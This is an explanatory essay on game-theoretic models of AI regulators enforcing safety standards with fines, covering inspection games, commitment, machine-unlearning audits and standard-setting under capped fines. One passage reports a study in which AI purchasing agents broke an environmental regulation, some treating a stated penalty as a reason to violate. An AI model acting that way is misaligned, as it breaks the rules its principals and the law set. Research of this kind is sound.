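# Enforcing AI safety standards through fines: games between regulators and developers

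## The players, their choices and the basic condition for compliance

In regulation by fines, a public authority sets a standard and takes money from those who fall short of it. For AI, the standard is the level of safety effort, testing or disclosure that the law requires of a developer. A company might have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. Whether it complies depends partly on what it stands to lose. Economists have studied that decision formally since the late 1960s, often in cases of pollution, tax evasion and ordinary crime. Game theorists have studied the related problem of how an inspector should spread a few visits over a long period, and research on AI developers draws on both bodies of work.

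### The two players

In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) describe a developer that wants the largest return from selling its technology and a regulator that wants to reduce the harm AI may do while keeping innovation going. These aims conflict only partly, since both sides lose if a model causes a disaster and both gain from a product that is useful and safe.

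The developer can either comply, which means meeting the standard and bearing the cost, or defect, which means falling short and saving that cost. The cost covers staff, computing time for tests and legal work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects estimates that bringing some systems into line with the European Union's AI Act costs as much as €400,000, or up to 17% on top of development costs, compared with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may care more about time, because a rival can release first while it is still testing. Real companies can also comply partially, but limiting the choice to two options keeps the arithmetic simple.

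*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists four choices for the state: the rule that triggers a sanction, the form of the sanction, its size, and the probability of detecting offenders. A fine for breaking a safety standard settles the form, which is money, and part of the rule. The developer pays only if it fell short of the standard, whereas under strict liability it would pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been. Polinsky and Shavell call this a fault-based rule and point out that the regulator needs more knowledge to apply it, because it has to know what precautions cost as well as how much harm they prevent. An advantage of the rule is that nobody pays a fine if every developer meets the standard.

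The regulator chooses how demanding the standard is, how large the fine is, and how much effort to put into detection. That effort determines the detection probability, which is the chance that the regulator finds a violation, proves it and imposes a sanction. If the regulator uncovers missing safety tests but loses in court, the violation doesn't count as detected, because the developer isn't sanctioned.

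### The basic condition

Let *C* be the cost of compliance, *F* the fine and *p* the detection probability. A developer that complies pays *C* for certain. A developer that defects pays *F* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so on average it pays *p* × *F*, the expected fine. Suppose that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about average costs and is indifferent to how widely they vary. It then complies when

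*C* ≤ *p* × *F*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *C* / *F*.

When the two sides are equal, the developer has no reason to prefer either choice, and the usual convention is that it complies. Polinsky and Shavell state the same condition for an offender, who commits the harmful act if and only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. They note that the gain can be the saving from skipping a precaution, such as pollution control equipment. An AI company that skips safety work gains in the same way.

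For example, if defecting saves the developer 100 and the largest fine the law allows is 400, the detection probability must reach 100/400, or 25%. At 20%, the expected fine is 80, so the developer gains 20 on average by defecting. At 30%, the expected fine is 120, so it loses 20 on average. If the regulator imposed a fine of only 200, it would need a detection probability of 50%. A fine below 100 would not deter defection even if detection were certain, because paying it would be cheaper than complying.

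A developer that is caught often loses more than the fine. It may also have to do the missing safety work, or it may lose customers. If being caught brings an extra loss of 100, the total rises to 500 and the required probability of detection falls to 20%. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include reputational loss in what they call the compliance game. A firm in this game complies if its compliance cost is below the detection probability times the sum of the fine and the reputational loss. Their example uses the maximum penalty for failed safeguards under India's data protection act, 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), with an illustrative reputational loss of 100 crore and an annual compliance cost of 10 crore. The firm then complies at any detection probability above 2.9%. They conclude that the fine is already large enough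 and that compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

That conclusion depends on a fine 25 times the cost of compliance, a cost the book chose for illustration. In the example of 100 and 400, the fine is only four times the saving, and detection has to be so frequent because the ceiling on the fine is low. Darapaneni and colleagues define their probability as the chance that a breach occurs multiplied by the chance that someone detects and sanctions it. A regulator that learns of skipped precautions only after an accident can therefore never have a higher chance of detecting them than the chance of the accident itself. For AI risks that are rare and severe, this would make enforcement after the event very weak, which is one reason to check for missing tests directly.

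### Becker's case for high fines and rare detection

The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth century, when Jeremy Bentham, according to Polinsky and Shavell, linked the size of a penalty to the chance of incurring it. The economist Gary Becker developed the modern version in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, so he needed no special theory of criminal character. He then looked for the level of enforcement that society should choose to minimise the total loss from crime.

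The loss in Becker's formula has three parts: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Detection is expensive because it takes police, courts and equipment. Prison is expensive too. A fine is different because the offender's loss is someone else's revenue, and Becker put its social cost, apart from collection, at "about zero". Increasing the size of the fine therefore raises the expected fine without using up resources, unlike increasing the chance of detection.

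A risk-neutral offender responds only to the product of the detection probability and the fine. If the regulator halves the probability and doubles the fine, the number of offences stays the same while the enforcement budget shrinks, and the regulator can repeat this step. For example, if each percentage point of detection costs the regulator 1, deterring the developer that saves 100 costs 25 with a fine of 400, 10 with a fine of 1,000, and 1 with a fine of 10,000. Becker concluded that for risk-neutral offenders the loss would be smallest with the probability arbitrarily close to zero and the fine raised to match.

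Becker did not think this was good policy in general. Offenders who like risk respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, so they commit more crime when punishment becomes harsher but less certain. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in which the probability usually had the larger effect. According to the *Award ceremony speech* for his 1992 Nobel Prize, empirical work connected with his theory also found that a higher chance of conviction discourages crime more than harsher punishment does. This evidence concerns robbers and burglars, and it may not apply to companies with legal departments. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. In that case, the regulator cannot raise the fine without lowering the probability of conviction.

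Polinsky and Shavell add a limit that Becker did not treat formally: an offender cannot pay more than it owns. Becker's argument then implies that the regulator should set the fine at this ceiling and make detection as rare as the ceiling permits, which is how the figures of 400 and 25% are related. Polinsky and Shavell also cite research in which higher sanctions lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection, and an AI company would have many ways to do that.

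Wrongful accusations also change the result. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) restates Becker's argument for a firm that audits people who may be gaming an automated decision. If the firm counts only its own costs, it picks the highest penalty allowed and the lowest detection rate that still deters. If it also counts the harm to people it wrongly accuses, and that harm grows faster than in proportion to the penalty, the best penalty can be below the maximum. In the worked case, where the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on the gain from gaming, so a larger gain calls for more detection at the same penalty. In the AI case, if the developer's saving from defecting doubled to 200, the regulator would leave the fine at 400 and raise the detection probability to 50%. A regulator already charging the maximum fine would have to do this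 anyway, but here the reasoning would hold even without a maximum. This reasoning deserves more weight for a duty to test "adequately" than for a duty to file a report by a certain date, which leaves little room for false accusation.

### Leaders, followers and commitment

In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Gary Becker*, Becker recalled arriving for an examination at Columbia University and deciding whether to park illegally or use a paid lot a couple of blocks away. On the walk over, he realised that if he was estimating his chances of being caught, the police must be making estimates about people like him. The basic condition covers only the driver's decision, but the problem becomes a game once the police are also making calculations about drivers.

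The order of moves matters in such a game. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds. If the regulator leads, it announces a detection probability and a fine of 400, and the developer then picks its best response, the action that serves it best given that announcement. The developer's best response is to comply if the detection probability is at least 25% and to defect otherwise.

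Before announcing anything, the regulator can work out the best inspection rate by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision back to the first. The developer decides last and switches to compliance at 25%. Announcing 24% would mean paying for inspections that do not change its choice, while announcing 40% would cost more than 25% and achieve the same compliance. The regulator therefore announces 25%, provided that compliance is worth the expense. The developer is indifferent at exactly 25%, so if the regulator doubted that it would comply, it could announce 26%.

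A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It is the standard notion of equilibrium when players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader moves first and picks the move that works out best for it given how the follower will respond, and the follower then chooses its best response. Once the follower has acted, the leader might gain by switching to a different move if the follower's choice stayed fixed.

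If the developer believes the announcement and complies, inspecting it costs money and uncovers nothing, so the regulator would be better off not inspecting. A developer that foresees this will not believe the announcement and will defect. The 25% policy therefore works only if the regulator has commitment, the ability to bind itself to an announced policy even when it would later prefer to depart from it. A statute that fixes the number of audits each year could provide commitment, as could a separate inspectorate with a budget that it can spend only on inspections.

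An inspector can benefit from committing to an inspection schedule even when the schedule itself stays the same. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and an inspected party that chooses when to violate. When both choose at the same time, they reach a mixed equilibrium. Each randomises so that the other gains nothing by changing its choice, and violations happen with some probability. When the inspector can commit to the same random schedule, the inspected party acts legally for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector is better off. Zhang and colleagues cite a general result that a leader does at least as well as it would in any Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. They also consider games in which the AI company leads and the regulator follows.

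### Omissions and evidence

The condition *C* ≤ *p* × *F* describes one developer facing one known rule on one occasion. Several features of AI regulation fall outside it:

- **Limits on fines.** If the saving from defecting rose to 500 while the ceiling stayed at 400, no detection probability would be high enough. The regulator would have to ease the standard or find a sanction other than a fine.
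- **Repeated dealings.** A developer that expects further inspections may comply today to protect its record, even when a single fine would not deter it.
- **Several developers.** One company's saving from defecting depends on what its rivals do. Products also pass through more than one company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model, and finds that a weak standard can make matters worse. Whenever this happens, the final product only just meets the standard.
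- **A regulator with its own interests.** Officials may care about budgets, careers or the success of a national industry, and enforce accordingly.
- **Rules that change.** A developer may have to decide on safety spending before it knows what the standard will be when the inspector arrives.

The developer also partly controls the probability of detection. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an AI vendor chooses how auditable its system is, and a more auditable system is more likely to produce usable evidence of harm. A vendor that fears fines could then save money by keeping worse records, unless the buyer or the law requires a minimum level of auditability.

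Formal models can show which of these features would overturn the basic condition, and in which direction, but not how large the effects are in practice. Experiments can measure these effects, within limits, because the researcher changes the fine or the detection probability and holds the rest constant. However, participants usually play for small stakes, and some are now AI systems. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had AI agents make large purchases under an environmental regulation when certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Compliance under identical conditions differed by 46 percentage points across models. They also found that stating a penalty could lead agents to treat a legal obligation as a calculation that favoured violation. This cannot happen under the basic condition, where adding a fine never reduces compliance.

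Studies of industries with a long history of fines, such as those that pollute, cover real companies with real money at stake. But regulators tend to inspect where they already suspect violations, so heavy enforcement and frequent violations appear together, and it is hard to isolate the effect of one on the other. The enforcement record against AI developers is the most direct evidence of how the new laws work, but it is short and omits violations that no regulator discovered, so it is not enough on its own to estimate the detection probability.

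## Who moves first: simultaneous choice, regulator first, developer first

The 25% detection probability in the running example came from the developer's costs alone. To predict what the regulator will do, we need its costs too. Suppose that an inspection costs the regulator 5 and an undetected violation does harm of 50. If there is a violation, an inspection always finds it in time to prevent the harm. Fines go to the treasury, so the regulator puts no value on the money. As before, complying costs the developer 100 and the fine is 400.

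The regulator and developer play an inspection game, in which the regulator chooses whether to check and the developer chooses whether to violate the standard. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of these games to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. The outcome depends heavily on who moves first and on what the second player can see.

### Both choose at once

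In the table, each cell gives the developer's loss first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 100, 5 | 100, 0 |
| **Developer defects** | 400, 5 | 0, 50 |

No cell is stable. If the developer complies, the regulator prefers not to inspect, which saves it 5. If the regulator doesn't inspect, the developer prefers to defect, which saves it 100. If the developer defects, the regulator prefers to inspect, because 5 is less than 50. If the regulator inspects, the developer prefers to comply. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed.

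As before, the developer is indifferent at an inspection rate of 25%. The regulator loses 5 if it inspects, whatever the developer does. If it doesn't inspect, it loses 50 times the chance of defection. These are equal when the developer defects 10% of the time. In general, with *k* for the cost of an inspection and *H* for the harm it averts,

inspection rate = *C* / *F*, and defection rate = *k* / *H*.

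The regulator loses 5 on average. Of this, 1.25 is the cost of inspections and 3.75 is harm from the 7.5% of cases in which the developer defects and isn't inspected. The developer loses 100 on average, the same as if it always complied.

The defection rate does not depend on the fine. If the legislature doubles the fine to 800, the inspection rate falls to 12.5% and the developer still defects 10% of the time. The regulator's expected loss is still 5, but the public is worse off because inspection spending falls to about 0.63 and expected harm rises to about 4.38.

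### Tsebelis's result and its limits

Tsebelis (1989) derived this result for police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. He was criticizing Becker and others, who took the chance of being caught as given and asked how offenders respond to it. Tsebelis objected that this chance, unlike the chance of rain, depends on how people behave, because police relax when drivers slow down. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

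Tsebelis accepted that a higher penalty may reduce violations in the short run. The police then notice that they are finding fewer violations and cut back on enforcement, and violations return to their old level. The same happens with rewards for good behaviour. If a subsidy lowered the developer's cost of complying from 100 to 60, the regulator would inspect 15% of the time and the developer would still defect 10% of the time. Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the example, a test that cut the cost of an inspection from 5 to 1 would reduce defection to 2%.

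Tsebelis cited as evidence a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter. This is weak support, because the review also found the data too poor to estimate the size of any effect. His model's more distinctive prediction is that inspections fall when fines rise. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examined this prediction in the laboratory.

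The result also holds only over a limited range. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that even with simultaneous moves, the result requires separate options, such as comply or defect, and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. In the example, a fine of 80 is less than the cost of complying, so the developer always defects and the regulator always inspects. Raising the fine from 80 to 400 cuts defection from 100% to 10%. Once the fine is above 100, raising it further doesn't change the defection rate.

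A further objection concerns the regulator's own interest in the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent, and takes tax evasion as its case. The example shows how much this can matter:

- **The regulator keeps the fines.** Catching a violation is now worth 450 to it: the averted harm of 50 plus the 400. It is indifferent when the developer defects about 1.1% of the time, and if the fine doubles, this falls to about 0.6%.
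- **Fines are expensive to defend in court.** Suppose that each fine costs the regulator 5% of its amount in litigation. The defection rate is then about 17% with a fine of 400 and 50% with a fine of 800, because the regulator becomes reluctant to start a case.

A higher fine can reduce violations, increase them or have no effect on them, depending on how it changes the regulator's willingness to inspect. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game using mainly British research on offending, also finds that severity may have an effect, though a less certain one than incentives for people who obey the law. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) defended his result with two further models, one in which neither side has complete information and one with more than two options. Those models address doubts about how general the game is, but not the assumption about the regulator's payoffs,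 which looks like the weaker point for AI regulators.

### The regulator moves first

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. If the regulator can commit to inspecting slightly more than 25% of the time, the developer does better by complying. There is then no harm, and the regulator's only cost is inspections, at about 25% × 5 = 1.25, compared with a total of 5 under simultaneous moves. The inspection rate is almost the same in both cases, so the whole saving comes from preventing violations.

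Tsebelis argued that the order of moves made no difference. If the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, he reasoned, drivers stop speeding and the police will want to cut back. This assumes that the police are free to cut back, which the committed inspector in von Stengel's model is not. The disagreement is therefore about whether the regulator can commit to an inspection rate.

When the regulator can commit to an inspection rate first, a higher fine saves it money. With a fine of 800, it needs to inspect only slightly more than 12.5% of the time, which costs about 0.63. A fine of 4,000 lowers the cost to about 0.13. The developer complies in both cases. Becker's argument for high fines and rare detection works here because the regulator no longer responds to the developer's good behaviour by inspecting less.

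The idea goes back to the mathematician Michael Maschler, who in 1966 studied an inspector able to announce a random schedule and stick to it. According to von Stengel, Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspected party would choose what suited the inspector, and noted that otherwise a slightly higher inspection rate would make the party strictly prefer that choice. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, later proved that leading is an advantage in a broad class of games. Here, the regulator gains from moving first only if it can commit to a random schedule. If it could commit only to always inspecting or never inspecting, it would always inspect and lose 5, as in the simultaneous game.

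Moving first exposes the regulator to a risk that the formula does not show, because the developer's response switches abruptly at the threshold. If the regulator announces an inspection rate of 26% but defecting actually saves the developer 120, the threshold is 30% and the developer defects every time. The regulator then loses about 38. In this example, the regulator can add a safety margin at little cost, since an inspection rate of 40% costs only 2 and deters any developer that would save less than 160.

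Moving first also gives a bad result if the regulator keeps the fines. It can then announce an inspection rate slightly below 25%, let the developer defect, and gain about 61 on average, since the fines far exceed the harm it counts. Keeping the fines reduced defection to about 1% when both sides moved simultaneously, but it makes defection certain when the regulator leads. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) reached a related conclusion, that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase the number of infractions when the inspector leads. A regulator that can set its own inspection rate should probably not be funded by the fines it collects.

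### What makes the commitment believable

A developer may not fully believe the announcement. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will not inspect at all, it treats an announced inspection rate of 25% as 20%, which is too low to deter it. The regulator then has to announce slightly more than 31% and spend about 1.56. The required rate rises as the developer's doubt grows, and if the developer thinks the chance that the regulator will keep its promise is below one in four, even a promise to inspect every time will not deter it.

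A fixed budget or a legal duty to inspect helps, as the previous section noted, but when inspections are random, a developer that goes a year without one can't tell whether it was lucky or the regulator has stopped inspecting. Von Stengel's answer is a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities the inspected party can verify. For AI, this could be a public draw from a register of models due for release. The regulator would publish the odds beforehand and report afterwards that it had inspected each model drawn, so anyone could check whether it had done what it promised.

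How the regulator inspects matters as well as how often. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures and that these are plausible on their face. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies. Their models allow for false alarms. If a regulator that moves first gets everyone to comply, every alarm is false, but it must keep following up alarms because the deterrent depends on it. Officials who repeatedly find nothing will be tempted to stop, which is one way a commitment can weaken over time.

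### The developer moves first

The developer moves first when the regulator can see what the developer has done before deciding whether to act. Suppose the law requires a developer to publish its test results a month before releasing a model, and one developer announces a release date without publishing any. The regulator can open a case at a cost of 5, hold up the release and impose the fine of 400. It will do so, because the alternative is harm of 50. The developer can foresee this, so it runs the tests and publishes the results. The regulator then loses nothing, compared with 1.25 when it moves first.

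The regulator does so well as follower because it can see the violation without random checks. This works only for violations that are visible without an inspection. A published report may describe tests that nobody ran, and the regulator has to inspect to find that out, which brings back the original game.

In theory, a developer that moves first could benefit by committing to defect slightly less than 10% of the time. Inspections would then cost the regulator more than they saved, so it would not inspect, and the developer would lose about 90 instead of 100. But von Stengel points out that a party with a legal duty cannot openly declare that it will break that duty. A company could approach this outcome only tacitly, for example by cutting corners on a few of its many products.

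The developer's position is much stronger if its first move is irreversible. Suppose it skips the tests and publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run. The regulator can no longer avert the harm of 50. An inspection would still cost it 5, and it gets nothing from the fine, so it doesn't inspect. A developer that foresees this isn't deterred by the fine of 400. It defects and pays nothing, and the regulator loses 50.

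For many releases, late action can avert some but not all of the harm. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or repair it after release. In the example, the harm is 50 and an inspection costs 5, so the regulator will act if it can still avert more than 10% of the harm. Its threat to act therefore fails only when almost none of the harm can be averted.

Commitment helps the regulator most in the irreversible case. If it commits to investigating slightly more than 25% of releases, including those it can no longer stop, it still deters the developer, because the developer cares about the fine and not about whether the investigation does any good. The table compares the outcomes when the fine is 400.

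| Order of moves | Can inspection still avert the harm? | Developer's choice | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Yes | Defects 10% of the time | 5 |
| Regulator first, with commitment | Yes | Complies | about 1.25 |
| Developer first, violation visible | Yes | Complies | 0 |
| Developer first, violation visible | No | Defects | 50 |
| Regulator first, with commitment | No | Complies | about 1.25 |

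Compared with simultaneous moves, commitment saves the regulator 3.75 when inspection can avert the harm and almost 49 when it cannot. A regulator that doubts its power to commit can instead require developers to give notice before release, so that it sees violations while it can still stop them.

### Choosing the leader by sector

Zhang and colleagues propose that AI governance use both orders of moves. They would have the company move first in civil uses such as product recommendation at Amazon or Alibaba, where a bad suggestion does the customer little harm and a regulator would struggle to foresee where the technology is going. They want the regulator to move first in medicine, finance, autonomous driving and military systems, because errors there can do severe or irreversible harm and companies don't bear all of it. They also propose a capability threshold above which the regulator would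 move first in any sector.

The inspection game supports part of this scheme. If harm is irreversible, a regulator that waits for the company to move has no credible threat left, so the case for moving first is very strong. But severity alone doesn't determine the best order. In the example, a regulator that sees a violation and can still stop it does best by moving second, and this would remain true if the harm were 5,000. The choice depends on whether the regulator can see the violation in time and stop it, which neither of the scheme's criteria measures directly.

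In practice, it can also be hard to say which side leads. A government can write its rules first and still be the follower in enforcement if it decides case by case whether to pursue a company that has already released its model. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to classify problems. They define leadership by who acts first and leave the players' objectives as general functions, so their framework doesn't yield an inspection rate or a fine. They also sketch two extensions. In one, the regulator adds incentives that benefit the company, to steer it towards actions the regulator prefers. In the other, the regulator commits once and the company then makes a series of decisions, which is closer to how AI development proceeds.

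### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves a game about machine unlearning. European and Chinese law give people the right to have their personal data deleted, but a model trained on the data still carries its influence. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company operating the model has a reason to do it badly.

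The operator chooses a level *ε*, which is 0 if the influence of the data is completely gone and grows as the unlearning gets looser. The auditor chooses a number of tests, *m*, each costing *c*. If the operator fails any test, it pays the fine *F* and has to redo the unlearning to a required level *ε*₀. In the main analysis, the detection probability is

*D* = 1 − e^(−*mε*).

Two tests catch an operator with *ε* = 0.5 about 63% of the time, but one with *ε* = 0.1 only about 18% of the time. Let *u*(*ε*) be the value of the model to the operator, which rises as the unlearning gets looser. The payoffs are then

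operator: *u*(*ε*) − *D* × [*F* + *u*(*ε*) − *u*(*ε*₀)]

auditor: *γ*₁ × (*F* × *D* − *m* × *c*) − *γ*₂ × *ε*.

The operator's payoff is the value of its model minus the expected cost of failing the audit. The auditor's payoff rises with fines minus the cost of testing (weight *γ*₁) and falls with looser unlearning (weight *γ*₂).

With undisclosed audits, the two sides choose simultaneously, and there is a single equilibrium. In the simulations, a higher fine leads the operator to unlearn more thoroughly. The improvement is steep at first and levels off once the fine is about twice the cost of a test. This differs from Tsebelis's result, partly because the model, unlike his, lets the operator choose from a continuous range and assumes that the auditor values the fines. If the auditor didn't value them, it would have no reason to run undisclosed tests, because its payoff doesn't include the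 unlearning it forces the operator to redo. The operator would then ignore deletion requests entirely.

Lin and colleagues conclude that very high penalties can be counterproductive, because they impose social costs without proportional gains in compliance. The gains do become small as compliance levels off. But the social costs must come from outside the model, because the fine is only a transfer from the operator to the auditor. Wrongful fines could be one such cost, but the payoffs attach no cost to them.

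The model also predicts that more deletion requests can lead to fewer tests. As requests increase, unlearning damages the AI model more, so the operator does it less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to detect. If the fine is high enough, the auditor can then run fewer tests and still catch more violations. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, this happens once deletion requests cover more than 4.5% of the training data. Lin and colleagues find the pattern consistent with China, which required less frequent audits in 2025 and which they describe as having high fines and many requests. Comparing China with the European Union can illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it, because the two differ in many other ways.

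With disclosed audits, the auditor announces the number of tests first. Its total payoff is always higher than with undisclosed audits, in line with the general advantage of moving first. But if it gives enough weight to revenue, it announces fewer tests and the operator unlearns less thoroughly, which leaves the people who asked for deletion worse off. This resembles the regulator that announced slightly less than 25% to collect fines, so "cost-effective" in this model doesn't always mean better compliance.

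In the simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the operator's by up to 41%. The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, because the simulations used a small classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images. The auditor's payoff also adds money to a measure of how loose the unlearning is, so its zero point is arbitrary and a percentage change in it means little.

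Lin and colleagues treat disclosure as a commitment, but an auditor can publish a plan and then depart from it. When disclosure leads to fewer tests and looser unlearning, the auditor would gain by running more tests than it announced, because there are more fines to collect. The regulator in the running example is instead tempted to skip inspections it has promised. A rule that holds an auditor to its published plan may therefore need to set a maximum number of tests as well as a minimum.

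## Setting the standard and the fine together when fines are limited

In the examples so far, the standard cost the developer 100, and the regulator looked for a fine and an inspection rate to match. Often the limits on enforcement are already fixed, so the regulator has to consider what its fines can enforce when it chooses the standard. Suppose the law caps the fine at 400 and the regulator can afford a detection probability of at most 25%. The expected fine is then at most 100, so the developer complies with a standard that costs 90 but not with one that costs 110. If it defects, it has no reason to do even part of the safety work, since the fine is the same for a small shortfall as for a large one.

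### Why a stricter standard can reduce safety

Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser studied this problem in 1979, assuming a lump-sum penalty for any violation. As Jones (1989) summarises in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, they advise an agency that can't fully enforce its standard to choose, in most circumstances, a less stringent one than it would if everyone complied. This is because compliance costs differ between companies, and a stricter standard makes some of them stop complying. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution control, calls this "jumping" out of compliance.

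In a small example, three developers face the same standard, *s*, and meeting it costs them 50*s*², 100*s*² and 150*s*². Because these costs rise with the square of the standard, each further step in safety costs more than the last. The expected fine is 100, and a developer that defects does nothing to improve safety.

| Standard | Compliance costs | Who complies | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
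| 0.8 | 32, 64, 96 | All three | 2.4 |
| 1 | 50, 100, 150 | Low-cost and middle-cost developers | 2 |
| 1.2 | 72, 144, 216 | Low-cost developer only | 1.2 |

Raising the standard from 0.8 to 1.2 halves total safety. The lower standard is also better once costs are included. Suppose each unit of safety is worth 200 to the public. If all three developers were certain to comply, the best common standard would be 1, with benefits of 600 and costs of 300. But if the expected fine is only 100, a standard of 1 gives a net benefit of 250, while a standard of 0.8 gives 288.

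The advice has exceptions, and one may apply to AI. Adding up safety across developers makes sense only if a unit of safety is worth the same at each one. If a failure at the low-cost developer would do ten times as much harm as a failure at either of the others, total safety weighted by harm is 12 under a standard of 1.2, which only that developer meets, and 9.6 under a standard of 0.8, which all three meet. The company with the most capable models may well have the lowest testing costs, because it already has the staff and the computers. A regulator could also set separate standards. With 1.4 for the low-cost developer, 1 for the middle one and 0.8 for the high-cost one, all three comply and total unweighted safety is 3.2. But the regulator would need to know each company's costs, and companies have a reason to overstate them.

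The regulator might instead spend more on detection. Garvie and Keeler (1994) point out that much of the earlier literature, including Viscusi and Zeckhauser's paper, let the penalty depend on the firm's behaviour but not on the regulator's. The detection probability has to rise from 25% to 37.5% to make all three developers comply with a standard of 1. If an inspection costs 5, as in the inspection game, the increase adds about 1.9 to the regulator's costs and raises the net benefit from 288 to 300. The case for a laxer standard is therefore strongest when the regulator can't get the money or the skilled staff for more inspections.

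### When the fine grows with the shortfall

Jones showed that the advice depends on how the expected fine varies with the shortfall. Suppose the expected fine is 100 times the shortfall, so a developer that reaches 0.6 under a standard of 1 expects to pay 40. Each developer then adds safety until it meets the standard or the next step would cost more than the fine it avoids. If the standard is at least 1, the low-cost developer stops at 1, the middle one at 0.5 and the high-cost one at about 0.33. Above 1, all three fall short, and tightening the standard further raises their fines without changing how much safety they add.

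If the expected fine is instead 100 times the square of the shortfall, doubling the shortfall quadruples it. The developers then reach two-thirds, half and 40% of whatever the standard requires, so a stricter standard makes all of them safer. The table shows total safety under each kind of fine, with the expected fine still capped at 100.

| Expected fine | Standard of 0.8 | Standard of 1 | Standard of 1.2 |
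|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for any shortfall | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100 × shortfall | 1.63 | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| 100 × shortfall squared | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.88 |

The drop to 1.5 in the middle row comes from the cap. Under a standard of 1.2, the high-cost developer would spend about 17 on safety and expect to pay about 87 in fines, for a total of about 103. It does better by spending nothing on safety and paying 100 in fines. A capped fine is flat for large shortfalls even if it rises for small ones, so Viscusi and Zeckhauser's result holds again when the standard is strict enough.

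Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and found many in which the expected penalty varied. The policies in the environmental statutes of the time suggested that agencies short of resources should make their standards stricter, as in the bottom row. But the highest total in the table comes from a flat fine and a lax standard. Under a flat fine, a developer avoids the full 100 by taking the last step to compliance, whereas these graduated fines are very small for a near miss. Steeper graduated fines would narrow the gap.

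The standard also affects how much firms spend on lawyers. In a 1989 model by Kambhu that Heyes describes, a firm that falls short of the standard is fined in proportion to the shortfall, but can pay for legal work to reduce the fine. If the regulator relaxes the standard, less money is at stake, so the firm spends less on lawyers and expects to pay a larger share of any fine. Each further safety improvement then saves the firm more money, so it makes more improvements. In this model, relaxing the standard always improves the performance of violating firms. Heyes thinks this is always true only because of the particular form of the fine, but that the basic insight is useful. It seems relevant to AI companies that can afford years of appeals.

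The standard also affects the regulator's willingness to inspect. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* looks for standards that both induce companies to take care and motivate officials to look for violations. In the simultaneous inspection game, if easing the standard also reduces the harm of a violation from 50 to 40, the developer defects 12.5% of the time instead of 10%, because the regulator has less reason to check. The paper concludes that adjusting the standard can substitute for adjusting the fine when penalties are fixed, and that maximal fines may reduce welfare when standards are set optimally.

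### Why fines have limits

A company's assets limit the fine it can pay, just as a statutory cap limits the fine it can be charged. If the fine is 400 but a developer owns only 200, the detection probability needed to deter it doubles from 25% to 50%. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Companies can create this problem deliberately. Heyes cites a 1992 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found evidence that large American corporations put environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, recommend fining a principal, such as a contractor, when its agent can't pay. The same reasoning supports fining the parent company of an AI subsidiary.

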